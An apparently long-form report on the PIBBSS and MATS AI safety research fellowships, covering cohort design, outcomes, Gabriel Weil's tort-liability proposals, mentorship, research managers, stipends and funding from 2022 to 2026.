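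Using a comparison like this well requires knowing both fields in enough detail to notice where it fails. Few alignment researchers have time to master evolutionary biology, and few biologists have a professional reason to study alignment. PIBBSS therefore relied on fellows to know the outside field and mentors to know alignment. In the first year it asked mentors to propose the projects, reasoning that busy researchers would only supervise work on a comparison that seemed valuable.

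One proposed project started from an observation in ecology. Rainforests have plenty of energy and many species, a lot of which feed in simple, specialized ways. Places with less energy have fewer species, and some of these are more versatile at finding food. The aim was to find out whether this pattern also holds in deserts, mountains and seas, and whether it suggests that plentiful computing power would favor specialized AI services over general agents. The comparison could mislead because AI services, unlike rainforests, are designed. The organizers knew the risk of shallow analogies and hoped that the fellow and mentor would catch them.

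### The first cohort

The 2022 cohort had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, three from biology and two from economics. They took part in a six-week reading group on AI risk, then worked on their projects for 12 weeks at $3,000 a month. The program was mostly remote, with retreats near Oxford and Prague, and fellows could work from an office in Prague.

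In its review of that summer, PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that at least 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk. It also believed the program had a significant counterfactual effect on 12 fellows. The organizers made these assessments themselves, while applying for money to run the fellowship again.

The figure of 12 is particularly hard to rely on. The organizers justified it by saying that many of these fellows had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. This means the program could have changed what the fellows did, but it doesn't show that it did so. PIBBSS added that some fellows had taken jobs or changed their research direction, but did not say how many.

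About half of the PIBBSS projects were theoretical, dealing with questions such as what makes something an agent or how complex systems adapt. PIBBSS judged that roughly half of these gained momentum. It thought theory went fairly well because philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists already ask similar questions, so fellows and mentors shared much of their vocabulary.

Another five fellows tried to use ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to align AI systems built with current methods. Their results varied more, and their mentors were less excited about them afterwards. The projects that went well mostly belonged to fellows who already knew some machine learning. Under the original plan, the mentor would supply the knowledge of AI, but a reading group and a summer of supervision were apparently not enough for someone who also had to learn machine learning.

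The PIBBSS organizers' main regret was that the fellows had finished too little work that other people could read. One reader asked why the review did not link to any of the research. The organizers replied that some teams had posted their work, others had submitted papers to academic venues, and several had published nothing yet. Some fellows were still working on their projects, and some projects were mainly meant to help the mentor's own research. These explanations are reasonable, but outsiders still had little way to check the organizers' verdict.

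### Prague and London

The organizers changed the program in each of the next two years:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12, one of them part-time |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | At least 9 |
| Time together | Two retreats, with an optional office in Prague | Two retreats and six weeks in Prague | An opening retreat and three months in London |
| Typical fellow | Graduate-level researcher, with some less experienced people | Late-stage doctoral student or postdoc | More senior again |
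| Main additions | | Progress reports, a symposium and a shared residency | A dedicated program director |

The progress reports were a response to the shortage of output. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić explain in *Retrospective: PIBBSS Fellowship 2023* that fellows wrote one at the start, one in the middle and one at the end. Each report covered the project's goal and plan, how the work might reduce AI risk, what could make it fail and what the fellow had done so far. At the end of the summer, fellows presented their work at a symposium that drew about 170 visitors.

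These changes seem to have worked. The retrospective describes the work of all 18 fellows and marks only one as having submitted nothing in writing. The residency probably helped too, since one fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during the six weeks in Prague.

The 2023 fellows also had about three years more research experience on average than the first cohort. Less experienced fellows had struggled in 2022 and needed more structure, so PIBBSS became less willing to admit people without graduate-level research experience. It let a handful of the 2023 fellows work without a mentor. Because the organizers changed both the selection of fellows and the program at the same time, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reports and how much from better-prepared fellows.

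Some of the 2023 projects were close to the founders' original idea. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behavior of army ants, tested whether groups of language models can develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. Other fellows found that such comparisons had limits. One told the organizers that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be of no use for understanding AI models, which was useful to learn but less than PIBBSS had hoped for.

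In 2024 the fellowship moved to LISA, a shared office for AI safety work in London, where fellows could meet many more people in the field. PIBBSS hired Clem von Stengel to direct the program and organize extra events. It cut the closing retreat to save money, and later concluded that it had undervalued the retreat.

Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, produced one of that summer's clearest results. He worked on sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into a large number of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can understand. Clarke studied which features turned on together and found that they were not independent, although it is convenient to assume that they are. The pattern was heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of the combinations accounted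 for much of the overlap. Researchers who interpret features one at a time could therefore miss something that only makes sense across a group of features.

PIBBSS said Clarke's scientific background made the work more rigorous. This is a more modest benefit than PIBBSS's founders had in mind, because Clarke's project did not depend on an analogy with biology. He applied the habits of an experienced scientist to a question AI researchers were already asking.

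PIBBSS reported that the 2024 fellows produced work closer to publication than the previous cohort's and engaged more with current AI systems. One mentor described a result as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (research on the internal workings of neural networks), which is believable praise for three months' work by a newcomer. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 retrospective includes counts of successful fellows like those from 2022, so the claims of improvement are hard to check.

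### Gabriel Weil and tort law

Gabriel Weil was the only lawyer in the 2023 cohort. He taught at Touro University in New York and had worked mainly on environmental law. On the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he recalls that he had known about AI risk for over a decade but thought it was a technical problem he could contribute little to. His mentor was Alan Chan of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, who helped him with the technical side.

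Weil's project was about tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them. A company that deploys a risky AI system keeps the profits, while the public bears part of the risk. If the company has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to be careful. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that current American law falls short of this in two ways.

One is that victims usually have to prove negligence. They must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not count a decision not to build the system. There may be no such precaution for a system that even its developers do not fully understand. Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to some abnormally dangerous activities, and he thinks they could extend it to training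 and deploying unpredictable AI systems.

Strict liability does not help with the largest disasters, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, or there might be no working courts. Weil wants courts to charge for part of this risk in advance, by awarding punitive damages when a smaller accident occurs. Suppose a company should know that its system has a one in a million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $10 million. If the system causes a related but much smaller accident, a court could take that $10 million into account when setting damages.

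Companies could respond by suppressing the small accidents while leaving the larger danger in place. Weil would therefore award the largest damages when fixing the cause of the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. He asks technical researchers to help estimate how much such fixes would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He also proposes compulsory insurance, with stricter requirements for more dangerous systems, so that a company would have to persuade an insurer before going ahead.

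Under existing law, punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on harm that never happened, so Weil thinks his plan is more likely to be adopted through legislation than through the courts. A commenter on his summary objected that the plan only deters disasters that smaller accidents tend to precede. Weil agreed that it would not work very well if companies expected such accidents to be rare. Other scholars of AI governance have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people.

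In February 2025 Weil supported a Rhode Island bill in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025). The bill would make developers liable for some harms to people who were not using their systems, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly. It is milder than Weil's proposal, because developers could escape liability by showing that the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. A year later, legislators introduced another bill on liability for injuries caused by AI, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). A committee held that bill for further study in March 2026, according to the website BillTrack50.

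Weil's case is good evidence that a short fellowship can bring an established scholar into the field. He credits the fellowship with getting him involved, although he had already begun to reconsider his career. He also brought what the founders wanted from outsiders, a body of knowledge that few alignment researchers had. But he applied it to the regulation of companies that build AI, which did not require any parallel between natural and artificial intelligence. PIBBSS has found it harder to recruit people like him than natural scientists and philosophers. In 2022 it named law and political theory among the fields where its outreach had gone worst.

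### Papers and forum posts

PIBBSS blamed academic incentives for part of its low output in 2022. Doctoral students and postdocs need papers to get their next job, so the fellows tended to save their work for a paper instead of posting it on a forum, where other researchers could have criticized it during the summer. PIBBSS also suspected that outside commitments reduced the time some fellows spent on their projects and influenced which topics they chose.

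Papers from the fellowship can take a long time to appear. In an overview of the program, PIBBSS mentions a project on reinforcement learning that began in the 2022 fellowship and came out at a conference in 2024. A 2023 project on how AI agents can learn social norms also came out in 2024. Funders often have to decide whether to pay for the next summer within a few months of a cohort finishing, before work like this has appeared.

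After the first year, PIBBSS planned to be more careful about admitting people with conflicting commitments, but it then recruited more senior academics, who probably have more such commitments. The reports and the symposium were a better solution, because a fellow can write a short report or give a talk and still publish a paper later.

Papers also reach people that forum posts do not. Weil told AXRP that he hoped to persuade other legal scholars, since lawyers could then cite their articles to judges. He spent about six months on an 80-page law review article and also wrote short summaries for the alignment community. Writing both took extra work but seems the best arrangement for a fellow who belongs to two fields.

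### Pressure to become more conventional

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 and explained the decision in *Why I Funded PIBBSS* (2024). He thought MATS had the better overall mix of research, but that PIBBSS supported speculative work that other institutions neglected. Most MATS fellows became good at running and improving experiments, while Kidd saw PIBBSS as a better place for people who connect theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research.

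He also thought that such people ideally need 12 to 24 months of training. The PIBBSS fellowship lasts only about three months, so this was in effect an argument for the longer affiliate positions that PIBBSS had begun to offer in January 2024. One affiliate, the neuroscientist Adam Shai, founded the research organization Simplex and was due to mentor at MATS.

Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS might be moving towards mainstream research on interpreting AI models, and he urged it to "embrace the weird". PIBBSS had reasons to move towards the mainstream. Its first cohort had shown how difficult it was to apply distant fields to current AI systems, and Kidd observed that the large funders had become more interested in applied research. PIBBSS was also short of money. In one appeal, it said it had enough for only about six months and estimated that an extra fellow would cost about $20,000 if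 someone else paid the fixed costs.

Since then PIBBSS has added more specialized programs while keeping the broad fellowship. In 2025 it introduced a track on cooperation in AI systems, a year after a fund for cooperative AI helped pay for the fellowship. The funding platform Manifund counts 17 fellows in residence in 2025. The organization has also changed its name to Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, although the fellowship is still called PIBBSS. Harvard College (2026) lists Weil as a member of PrincInt's board.

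Several of the newer programs are for mathematicians. PrincInt advertised two-year postdoctoral positions at the Fields Institute in Toronto, on the mathematical foundations of interpreting AI models, paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. Many of the 2022 fellows did not have time to learn machine learning properly, but a two-year position allows for it.

PrincInt also worked with Iliad, an organization that promotes mathematical research on alignment. The two groups first planned a six-week residency. PIBBSS hoped that researchers would then either raise money to start their own groups or join existing projects. Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* describes how this plan became two programs in London. The Intensive is a month-long course in technical alignment for people strong in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Iliad and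 PrincInt ran the Iliad Fellowship, three months of mentored research, from June to August 2026. Applicants did not need a doctorate, and people who did well in the Intensive could go on to the fellowship.

A month of teaching is a more serious attempt to prepare outsiders than the 2022 reading group was. The Iliad programs also avoid some of the earlier difficulty by choosing people already trained in fields close to machine learning theory. They would have been little use to people from more distant fields, such as Weil or someone who studies army ants.

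The PIBBSS Fellowship still accepts researchers from other fields. The summer 2026 cohort in London received a stipend of $4,000 a month and help with housing. PrincInt then scheduled its first winter cohort for Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS planned for about 20 researchers and invited applications from fields including ecology, linguistics, political theory and mathematics. It offered $3,000 a month, the same as in 2022, but added accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. Applicants used to have to fit a project proposed by a mentor. They now develop one with PIBBSS during the interviews, which are also used to match them with a mentor.

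## How a MATS cohort is run, 2023 to 2026

PIBBSS has had about 20 fellows at most, so a few organizers can get to know all of them. MATS had 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24 and 120 in the summer of 2026. To support that many people, it gives each cohort a shared schedule of deadlines, meetings and talks, while the research differs from stream to stream. The winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS's fifth, is a good one to follow because MATS asked its fellows and mentors to rate nearly every part of the program.

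### Preparation and arrival

Earlier cohorts took a reading course, Alignment 201, before starting their research. In winter 2023–24 only people who wanted Neel Nanda as their mentor had to train beforehand. He accepted 30 of them for about five weeks of online training. They watched him do research live, read papers on the inner workings of neural networks and programmed in pairs. In the last two weeks each pair did a short research project, and Nanda chose 10 fellows mainly on the results.

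This gave Nanda much better evidence than an application form could, and the successful pairs arrived in Berkeley with a project already under way. But 20 people trained for weeks without getting a place. MATS thinks the training was probably worth it for them too, and notes that others chose to sit in on it knowing they could not advance. Some trainees also had to work without a stipend because money was short.

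The other fellows went straight to Berkeley. In place of the reading course, MATS held seven weekly discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is and which laws would reduce the risk from AI. It wanted fellows to understand the field beyond their own project and to think about which research matters most. The median fellow attended four discussions, and 57 percent would have preferred fewer. One fellow said a session and its reading took about half a day, which became hard to spare as deadlines approached. MATS decided to let later cohorts opt in.

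The research phase ran for ten weeks, from 8 January to 15 March 2024, at Lighthaven, a renovated inn where fellows lived and worked. MATS worried that this would exhaust people, but 44 of the 56 fellows who answered thought their work-life balance was right, while eight said they worked too much. Mentors were less happy with the building, and one complained of having to meet fellows on a couch in a public area.

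Only five fellows were fully remote. By the end, the median fellow had gained five people to ask for professional advice and five possible collaborators, while the remote fellows had gained fewer. The pattern was the same in the 2022 summer programs. But bringing everyone together is expensive, and it is difficult for people with families or visa problems. MATS now has offices in Berkeley and London and considers remote fellows case by case. The decision depends mainly on the mentor's preference, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

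### Choosing a project and planning it

In winter 2023–24, mentors most often shaped a project together with the fellow, though some assigned a topic or offered a list. The 2026 streams still vary in this way. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and fellows decide how to carry it out. In a stream on the mathematical theory of trustworthy AI, the mentor and fellows discuss possible topics and try to choose one by the second week. One biosecurity mentor in MATS's *Autumn 2026* lets fellows propose almost any useful and feasible project in the field.

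Anthropic's stream matches fellows with mentors through project pitches. At the start of the summer 2026 program, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitched projects they wanted to supervise. Fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. MATS then assigned the projects, and the person who had pitched each one became its main mentor.

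A fellow who takes a mentor's project can start quickly and knows that at least one expert wants the result. A fellow who looks for their own question may spend several weeks of a ten-week program on the search and still pick a bad one. But choosing questions is a large part of independent research, and a fellow who never has to do it gets little practice. The mentor also learns less about whether the fellow could work alone.

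MATS partly deals with this through the research plan, which every fellow in the winter cohort had to submit halfway through the research phase. It had three parts:

- the danger from AI that the research addresses, for 20 points
- an explanation of how the research could reduce that danger, for 40 points
- the planned work and its outputs, for 40 points

Ten alumni graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. Fellows must explain in the plan why their project is worth doing, even if they were given the project. On its fundraising page, MATS lists the plan among its safeguards against fellows deferring too much to their mentors.

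Fellows started planning their ten-week projects five weeks in, which is late. The plan was more useful after the program, because MATS had modeled it on the Long-Term Future Fund's application form and many fellows reused parts of it to apply to the fund. At the start of the program, 69 percent of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82 percent felt confident. The fund supported 30 of the 42 fellows who applied for money to continue. MATS credits the plan and its workshops for the rise in confidence, but by then fellows also had weeks of results to write about, which would make any proposal easier to write.

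### Time with mentors

Mentors met their fellows at least once a week. The median fellow estimated getting two hours of a mentor's time each week, including messages. The average was three hours, so a few fellows got much more than the rest. One fellow's mentor read updates every day and sent new ideas several times a week. Another fellow met a remote mentor for 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end and received encouragement but almost no help with the project.

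Fellows rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, a high score for something that takes up two hours of a working week. Only 38 percent called it the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the others chose their fellow participants.

The time mentors give fellows still varies. MATS promises at least an hour a week, but *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, by a member of the London staff, gives 30 minutes as the normal length of the weekly meeting. Several biosecurity mentors for autumn 2026 offer 30 to 60 minutes. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, fellows get at least an hour and often two or three.

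Fellows can get more supervision by having several mentors. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers there or learning about their work. One autumn 2026 mentor, who models epidemics, expects a postdoc or doctoral student from the same group to help the fellow every week. But mentors may want different things. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, one fellow had a mentor who wanted code and no discussion of the wider purpose, and another who left the direction so open that the fellow felt mostly alone. Anthropic's stream avoids this by giving each project a main mentor who makes the important decisions, while co-mentors give advice.

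### Research managers

Before that winter, MATS staff offered fellows optional coaching on planning, productivity and careers, but did not usually speak to mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so staff could easily miss a problem both fellows had.

In autumn 2023, MATS tried having a staff member meet weekly with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez of Anthropic. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing it needed, and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez, then summarized the answers for him. Perez said the summaries gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and MATS adopted the arrangement for most of the winter cohort.

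In *About my Job*, a research manager who worked in London in 2025 describes weekly meetings of about 30 minutes, plus roughly an hour of other work for each fellow. The manager and fellow spend part of the meeting preparing for the fellow's next meeting with the mentor, working out what the fellow is unsure about and needs to ask. Afterwards, the manager may comment on a draft, help with a job application or write up notes for the mentor, leaving out anything sensitive. Managers also help with quarrels between fellows and with everyday problems such as poor sleep.

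The London manager, who had spent ten years on technology products in finance, found that the job did not always require a deep technical understanding of a project. The manager found it harder to be critical enough. A manager who is too supportive at the start can leave a fellow running experiments that will not show anything.

Fellows can also talk more freely to a research manager than to a mentor. Mentors help decide who gets an extension, which gives fellows a reason to hide their difficulties from them. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after the research manager passed on what the fellows thought.

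On average, fellows rated their likelihood of recommending research management at 7.9 out of 10, and mentors at 7.7. MATS also asked how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as the meetings. The median answer was $1,000 from fellows and $3,000 from mentors, and the answers totaled about $184,000, though nobody had to pay the amount they named. MATS had only eight full-time staff around that time, so research management probably cost less than that total.

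The other estimates are no firmer. The median fellow reported getting 10 percent more done because of research management, but also reported gaining ten productive hours, which is only 2.5 percent of a ten-week program at 40 hours a week. Fellows may have gained the rest by choosing better tasks, or they may have been guessing. The mentors' answers to another question are more convincing, since 57 percent said they would probably not have found the time to do this work themselves. All but one of the mentors who answered wanted to keep the same research manager. Their main criticism, made by 40 percent of those with a manager, was that the manager could have more research experience.

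### Seminars and the closing presentation

MATS cut the number of seminars to 12 that winter. The seminars were meant to introduce fellows to research outside their own stream, and the speakers included Lennart Heim, the former SERI fellow, and Evan Hubinger. Fellows rated the seminars 6.8 out of 10 on average, where 10 meant that a talk had significantly changed their interests or priorities. MATS also held workshops on subjects such as burnout and testing language models, and a career fair with 12 organizations. Most fellows thought that seminars and workshops accounted for a small part of the program's value.

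Fellows could take personal problems and conflicts to a community manager. Most met with the manager once, and the median fellow gained no productive hours from it, but a few benefited a great deal. MATS tries to keep this support separate from evaluation, so that asking for help does not harm a fellow's chances of staying.

At the end, each fellow gave a ten-minute talk at a two-day symposium open to researchers from the area. The audience awarded up to 50 points for what the fellow had done, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. A typical talk scored 86 out of 100. Many of the graders were other fellows, alumni or MATS staff, so the score is not a demanding test of the research. The talks were probably more useful as practice and as a way to show fellows' work to potential employers and collaborators.

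MATS also saw from the symposium how narrow the cohort's interests had become, since about half of the talks involved interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It therefore planned to give more places to other subjects, including tests for dangerous abilities and ways to control models that might misbehave.

### How fellows and mentors judged the cohort

Fellows rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 9.2 out of 10 on average, and mentors at 8.2. Fellows also rated their own abilities at the start and end, on scales of 1 to 10:

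| Ability | Average change |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the main alignment organizations' research | +1.9 |
| Technical skill in their own area | +1.5 |
| Judgment about research directions | +1.4 |
| Understanding of how their work could reduce risk | +1.3 |

The pattern is believable, because people can learn what other researchers are doing faster than they can develop good judgment. The size of the gains is harder to trust, because fellows could not see their first answers and some rated themselves lower at the end, perhaps because they had discovered how much they did not know.

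Halfway through, mentors assessed 56 of the fellows. They thought 77 percent could be first author of a paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to, 41 percent could get an offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 16 percent could found a new safety research organization. These are predictions by people who had chosen the fellows, and the predictions don't distinguish what fellows learned at MATS from what they could already do when they arrived.

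When MATS asked fellows what they would have done without the program, about 24 percent expected to be researching alignment alone, 13 percent researching it with a mentor, and 21 percent working at a technology company on something else. For many fellows, then, MATS mainly improved the conditions for work they already wanted to do.

At the end of the ten-week program, over 60 percent of fellows still said they had too few publications, the most common obstacle to a career in the field. More fellows worried about funding than at the start, when they had just secured a stipend.

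### The extension

The extension gives fellows time to turn a project into a paper and plan their next job, with less help from their mentors. It also gives MATS and the mentors more time to evaluate the fellows.

Fifty of the winter fellows applied to stay from April to July 2024. When MATS reported on the cohort, it had accepted 36 of them and had two decisions pending. It considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade for the research plan, and whether the fellow had a grant from an outside funder, which served as a second opinion on the research. Just over half of the 36 worked at LISA in London, and others stayed in Berkeley or worked remotely.

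MATS's *Program Overview* once described extensions as lasting four months and going to "select" fellows. They now last 6 to 12 months, and MATS (2026) reports that over 80 percent of fellows receive one. Extended fellows are offered $7,680 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. MATS now funds extensions itself, so fellows no longer need an outside grant. It has replaced the outside funder's judgment with the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones.

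Most fellows receive an extension, so the extension decision does not filter them very much. MATS has in effect become a program of 9 to 15 months, which fellows may leave or be turned away from after about three months. This suits mentors who are unsure about a newcomer, but fellows have to produce something presentable within weeks, which favors questions that give quick results.

A single long program would allow slower work but require more confidence in people before they start. MATS is now also trying this, and has opened applications for a Residency that will take up to 30 people a year in three intakes, after an interview or a paid work test. When raising money for it, Kidd described a residency of one to two years.

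### Stipends and the cost of a fellow

In summer 2023, fellows received $40 an hour. MATS then asked alumni the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $13.50 an hour, and 35 percent would have taken part unpaid. For the winter, MATS and AI Safety Support, which paid the stipends according to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, cut the rate to $30. The lower rate would have been enough for 85 percent of the alumni, and the savings paid for about 18 more fellows.

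As MATS recognized, the survey could not reach people who had stayed away because the stipend was too low. Alumni also knew how much they had gained from the program, which applicants can only guess. MATS heard of one person who did not apply because of the cut. Still, 18 extra places in a cohort of 63 is a large gain, and the decision seems right for a program that was turning away good applicants for lack of money.

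The rate has since gone back up, and MATS and later announcements also include a growing budget for computing:

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Stipend per hour, at 40 hours a week | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 weeks | $4,800 a month | $30 | Costs reimbursed |
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | About $31 | $12,000 in total |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | About $31 | $8,000 a month |
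| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | $40 | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 on technical tracks |

Under the terms for winter 2027, the computing budget on technical tracks can now be more than twice the stipend (MATS, 2026). This money lets fellows run larger experiments but makes each place more expensive.

In early 2024, MATS put the cost of a fellow in the main program at about $35,000, excluding staff time. Small donations had let it add 8.5 fellows that winter for $22,400 each, and it expected that it could add more in summer 2024 for $24,400 each. An extra fellow costs less than the average one as long as MATS does not need more staff or a bigger office. For summer 2025, Kidd asked donors for $35,000 per additional fellow.

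Grants give a rough idea of the full cost. Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $732,631 for winter 2023–24, close to the $756,000 needed for 63 ten-week stipends. It recommended another $2,641,368 to BERI for MATS. If both grants went entirely to the winter cohort, they covered about $53,600 per fellow, including staff costs. Smaller donors also contributed, and some of the BERI money may have paid for other things.

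An extension now costs far more per fellow than the main program. On the autumn 2026 terms, a fellow who uses the whole computing budget receives about $30,000 in stipend and computing over ten weeks. A six-month extension adds $94,000 and a 12-month extension $188,000.

This growth has depended on one source of money. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $6.2 million in cash donations for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, a closely connected foundation, provided about 96 percent of the 2025 total.

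### What changed as MATS grew

The number of mentors has risen faster than the number of fellows. The winter 2023–24 cohort had about three fellows per mentor. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and the summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. Fellows don't necessarily get more attention, since a mentor may share a project with several other mentors.

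Some parts of the program stopped working at this size. Ten-minute talks by 98 fellows would take more than 16 hours, so in summer 2025 MATS chose ten fellows to give talks and had everyone present a poster. Most fellows lost the chance to address the whole audience, but a poster session lets visitors spend longer on the work that interests them. In admissions, streams used to review their own applicants, and summer 2026 was the first cohort with a central review, according to an analysis by MATS (2026).

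MATS's research management department has grown large and now lists more than 25 research managers. They include a former diplomat, an actuary, a baseball data analyst and a machine learning researcher who worked at NASA. Many have doctorates, which partly meets the mentors' earlier request for managers with more research experience. MATS's job listing *Senior Research Manager* describes a post that involves leading three or four other research managers. The London manager had become a senior research manager and was spending less than half the working week directly supporting fellows.

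In autumn 2026 MATS also went from two cohorts a year to three. Because extensions last at least six months, cohorts now overlap. If three quarters of the 120 summer fellows stayed on, about 90 were still in the program when the autumn cohort arrived on 28 September. New fellows can learn from them, but staff and mentors have to support both groups at once.

The autumn cohort added two tracks, bringing the total to seven. The biosecurity track covers work such as planning stockpiles of protective equipment, detecting outbreaks early and estimating how far AI could help someone make a biological weapon. One of its mentors offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy and warns applicants not to expect help with code. The founding and field-building track is a bigger departure, because it is for people who want to start new AI safety initiatives, and the program had been designed to produce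 research. Around 10 percent of alumni had already co-founded an organization or team.

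## Why mentors take part and how their number limits the programs

MATS had about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows in summer 2026. Most mentors in these programs have full-time jobs elsewhere, so the programs depend on how much time they are willing to give and whether their employers allow it.

### Who the mentors are and who pays for their time

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS advertised mentors from three frontier labs (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), the UK government's AI Security Institute, policy research groups such as RAND and GovAI, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. SPAR, which is part-time and remote, has mentors from many of the same organizations. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind, RAND, the AI Security Institute, and universities including Cambridge, Harvard and MIT.

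Most mentors seem to be unpaid. After choosing its winter 2024–25 mentors, MATS thanked those who had "volunteered to give their time". The 2025 advertisement *Mentor* calls SPAR a "volunteer research program". One exception, a three-month program with an in-person week in Cambridge, offers mentors $30 an hour plus travel and accommodation. That rate is a token payment for a senior researcher, since MATS paid its fellows the same in winter 2023–24.

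In MATS's survey that winter, mentors who said that research managers had saved them time valued that time at about $690 an hour on average. At that rate, a mentor who spends two hours a week on a fellow for ten weeks gives time worth about $13,800, on top of the roughly $35,000 that MATS was spending on each fellow. The hourly figure is probably too high, because MATS divided the value mentors put on research management by the hours it saved them, and mentors also valued research management for other reasons.

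Mentors with jobs must either work extra hours or mentor on their employer's time. In winter 2023–24, 74 percent of MATS mentors said mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing outside the program, so those with jobs probably did much of their mentoring on their employers' time.

An employer can also ask for that time back. If a program had 40 mentors with three fellows each, and 10 of those mentors worked for one lab, a change in the lab's policy could remove 30 of the 120 places. Losing mentors in the middle of a program would be worse, because fellows would lose the person who knew their project and could vouch for them. Individual mentors do drop out. Three streams left before or during the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS (2026), though possibly for reasons unrelated to their employers. Shared supervision protects fellows when one mentor leaves, but not when all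 the co-mentors work for the lab that withdraws.

### What mentors gain and give up

Most mentors hope to get help with their own research. In winter 2023–24, the benefits MATS mentors reported most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general, and advancing their own projects. Far fewer said the program had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS thought first-time mentors had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks.

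Some mentors got what they wanted. One said a benchmark for interpretability research was getting done only because of MATS. Vanessa Kosoy had gained a researcher for her agenda from the previous cohort. Another mentor thought the experience had mattered more than the research, and felt confident enough to take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two.

PIBBSS mentors put more weight on new ideas. The main benefits mentors reported in 2022 were clearer thinking about a research direction, new collaborators, and work finished with the fellow. In 2023 one mentor reported receiving "pages worth of useful mathematical and philosophical insights every single week" in return for very little effort. Another, who worked at a university where almost nobody studied alignment, was glad to have two people to discuss ideas with.

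Mentors also spend a long time working with people they might want to hire. MATS says that fellows in its Megastream, the large shared stream that includes Anthropic's mentors, often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

Mentoring takes time away from mentors' own research. In winter 2023–24, 95 percent of MATS mentors said an additional fellow would slow their own projects, and 20 percent said it would leave less time for their other fellows. Choosing fellows takes time too. One mentor, who knew an applicant personally, scored every applicant on a spreadsheet to avoid favoritism and called the process "kind of a pain".

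PIBBSS has asked its mentors whether mentoring is worthwhile. In 2022, 8 of the 10 who answered called the fellowship an equal or better use of their time, including 6 who called it strictly better. In 2024, 8 of 9 were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again, 6 of 8 rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and most found mentoring more useful than their typical work.

The samples are so small that one person changes the result by 10 percentage points or more. The 2022 fellowship had 14 mentors, and if the four who did not answer were all disappointed, the figure would fall from 80 percent to 57 percent. Everyone surveyed had also already agreed to mentor, presumably because they expected it to be worth their time. The number of people who apply to be mentors is better evidence, because applying commits them to some work.

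### More volunteers than places

MATS now turns away most people who apply to mentor, though Kidd has described mentors as "a scarce group". For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS had planned for 80. For summer 2025, 115 applied and about half became mentors. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post from late 2025, Kidd says that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026.

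MATS is therefore short of mentors it considers good enough, and sometimes of money. In winter 2024–25, 12 outside advisors scored the mentor applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, then added some who scored between 5 and 7 to broaden the research, for a total of 38 mentors. It accepted 11 of the 18 applicants who worked on overseeing and controlling AI systems, but only 7 of the 24 who worked on interpretability, which had dominated the previous winter's projects.

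MATS has reason to be careful about this balance because the field is small. It estimated in 2024 that there were only about 500 technical AI safety researchers, so a cohort of 60 trained in one style of research could noticeably change the field. The field's small size also gives the advisors a lot of influence. Some of them, including Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, have been MATS mentors, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. It first kept the advisors' names private so that they could be frank, but named 10 of the 12 after a reader objected that outsiders had no way to judge the process.

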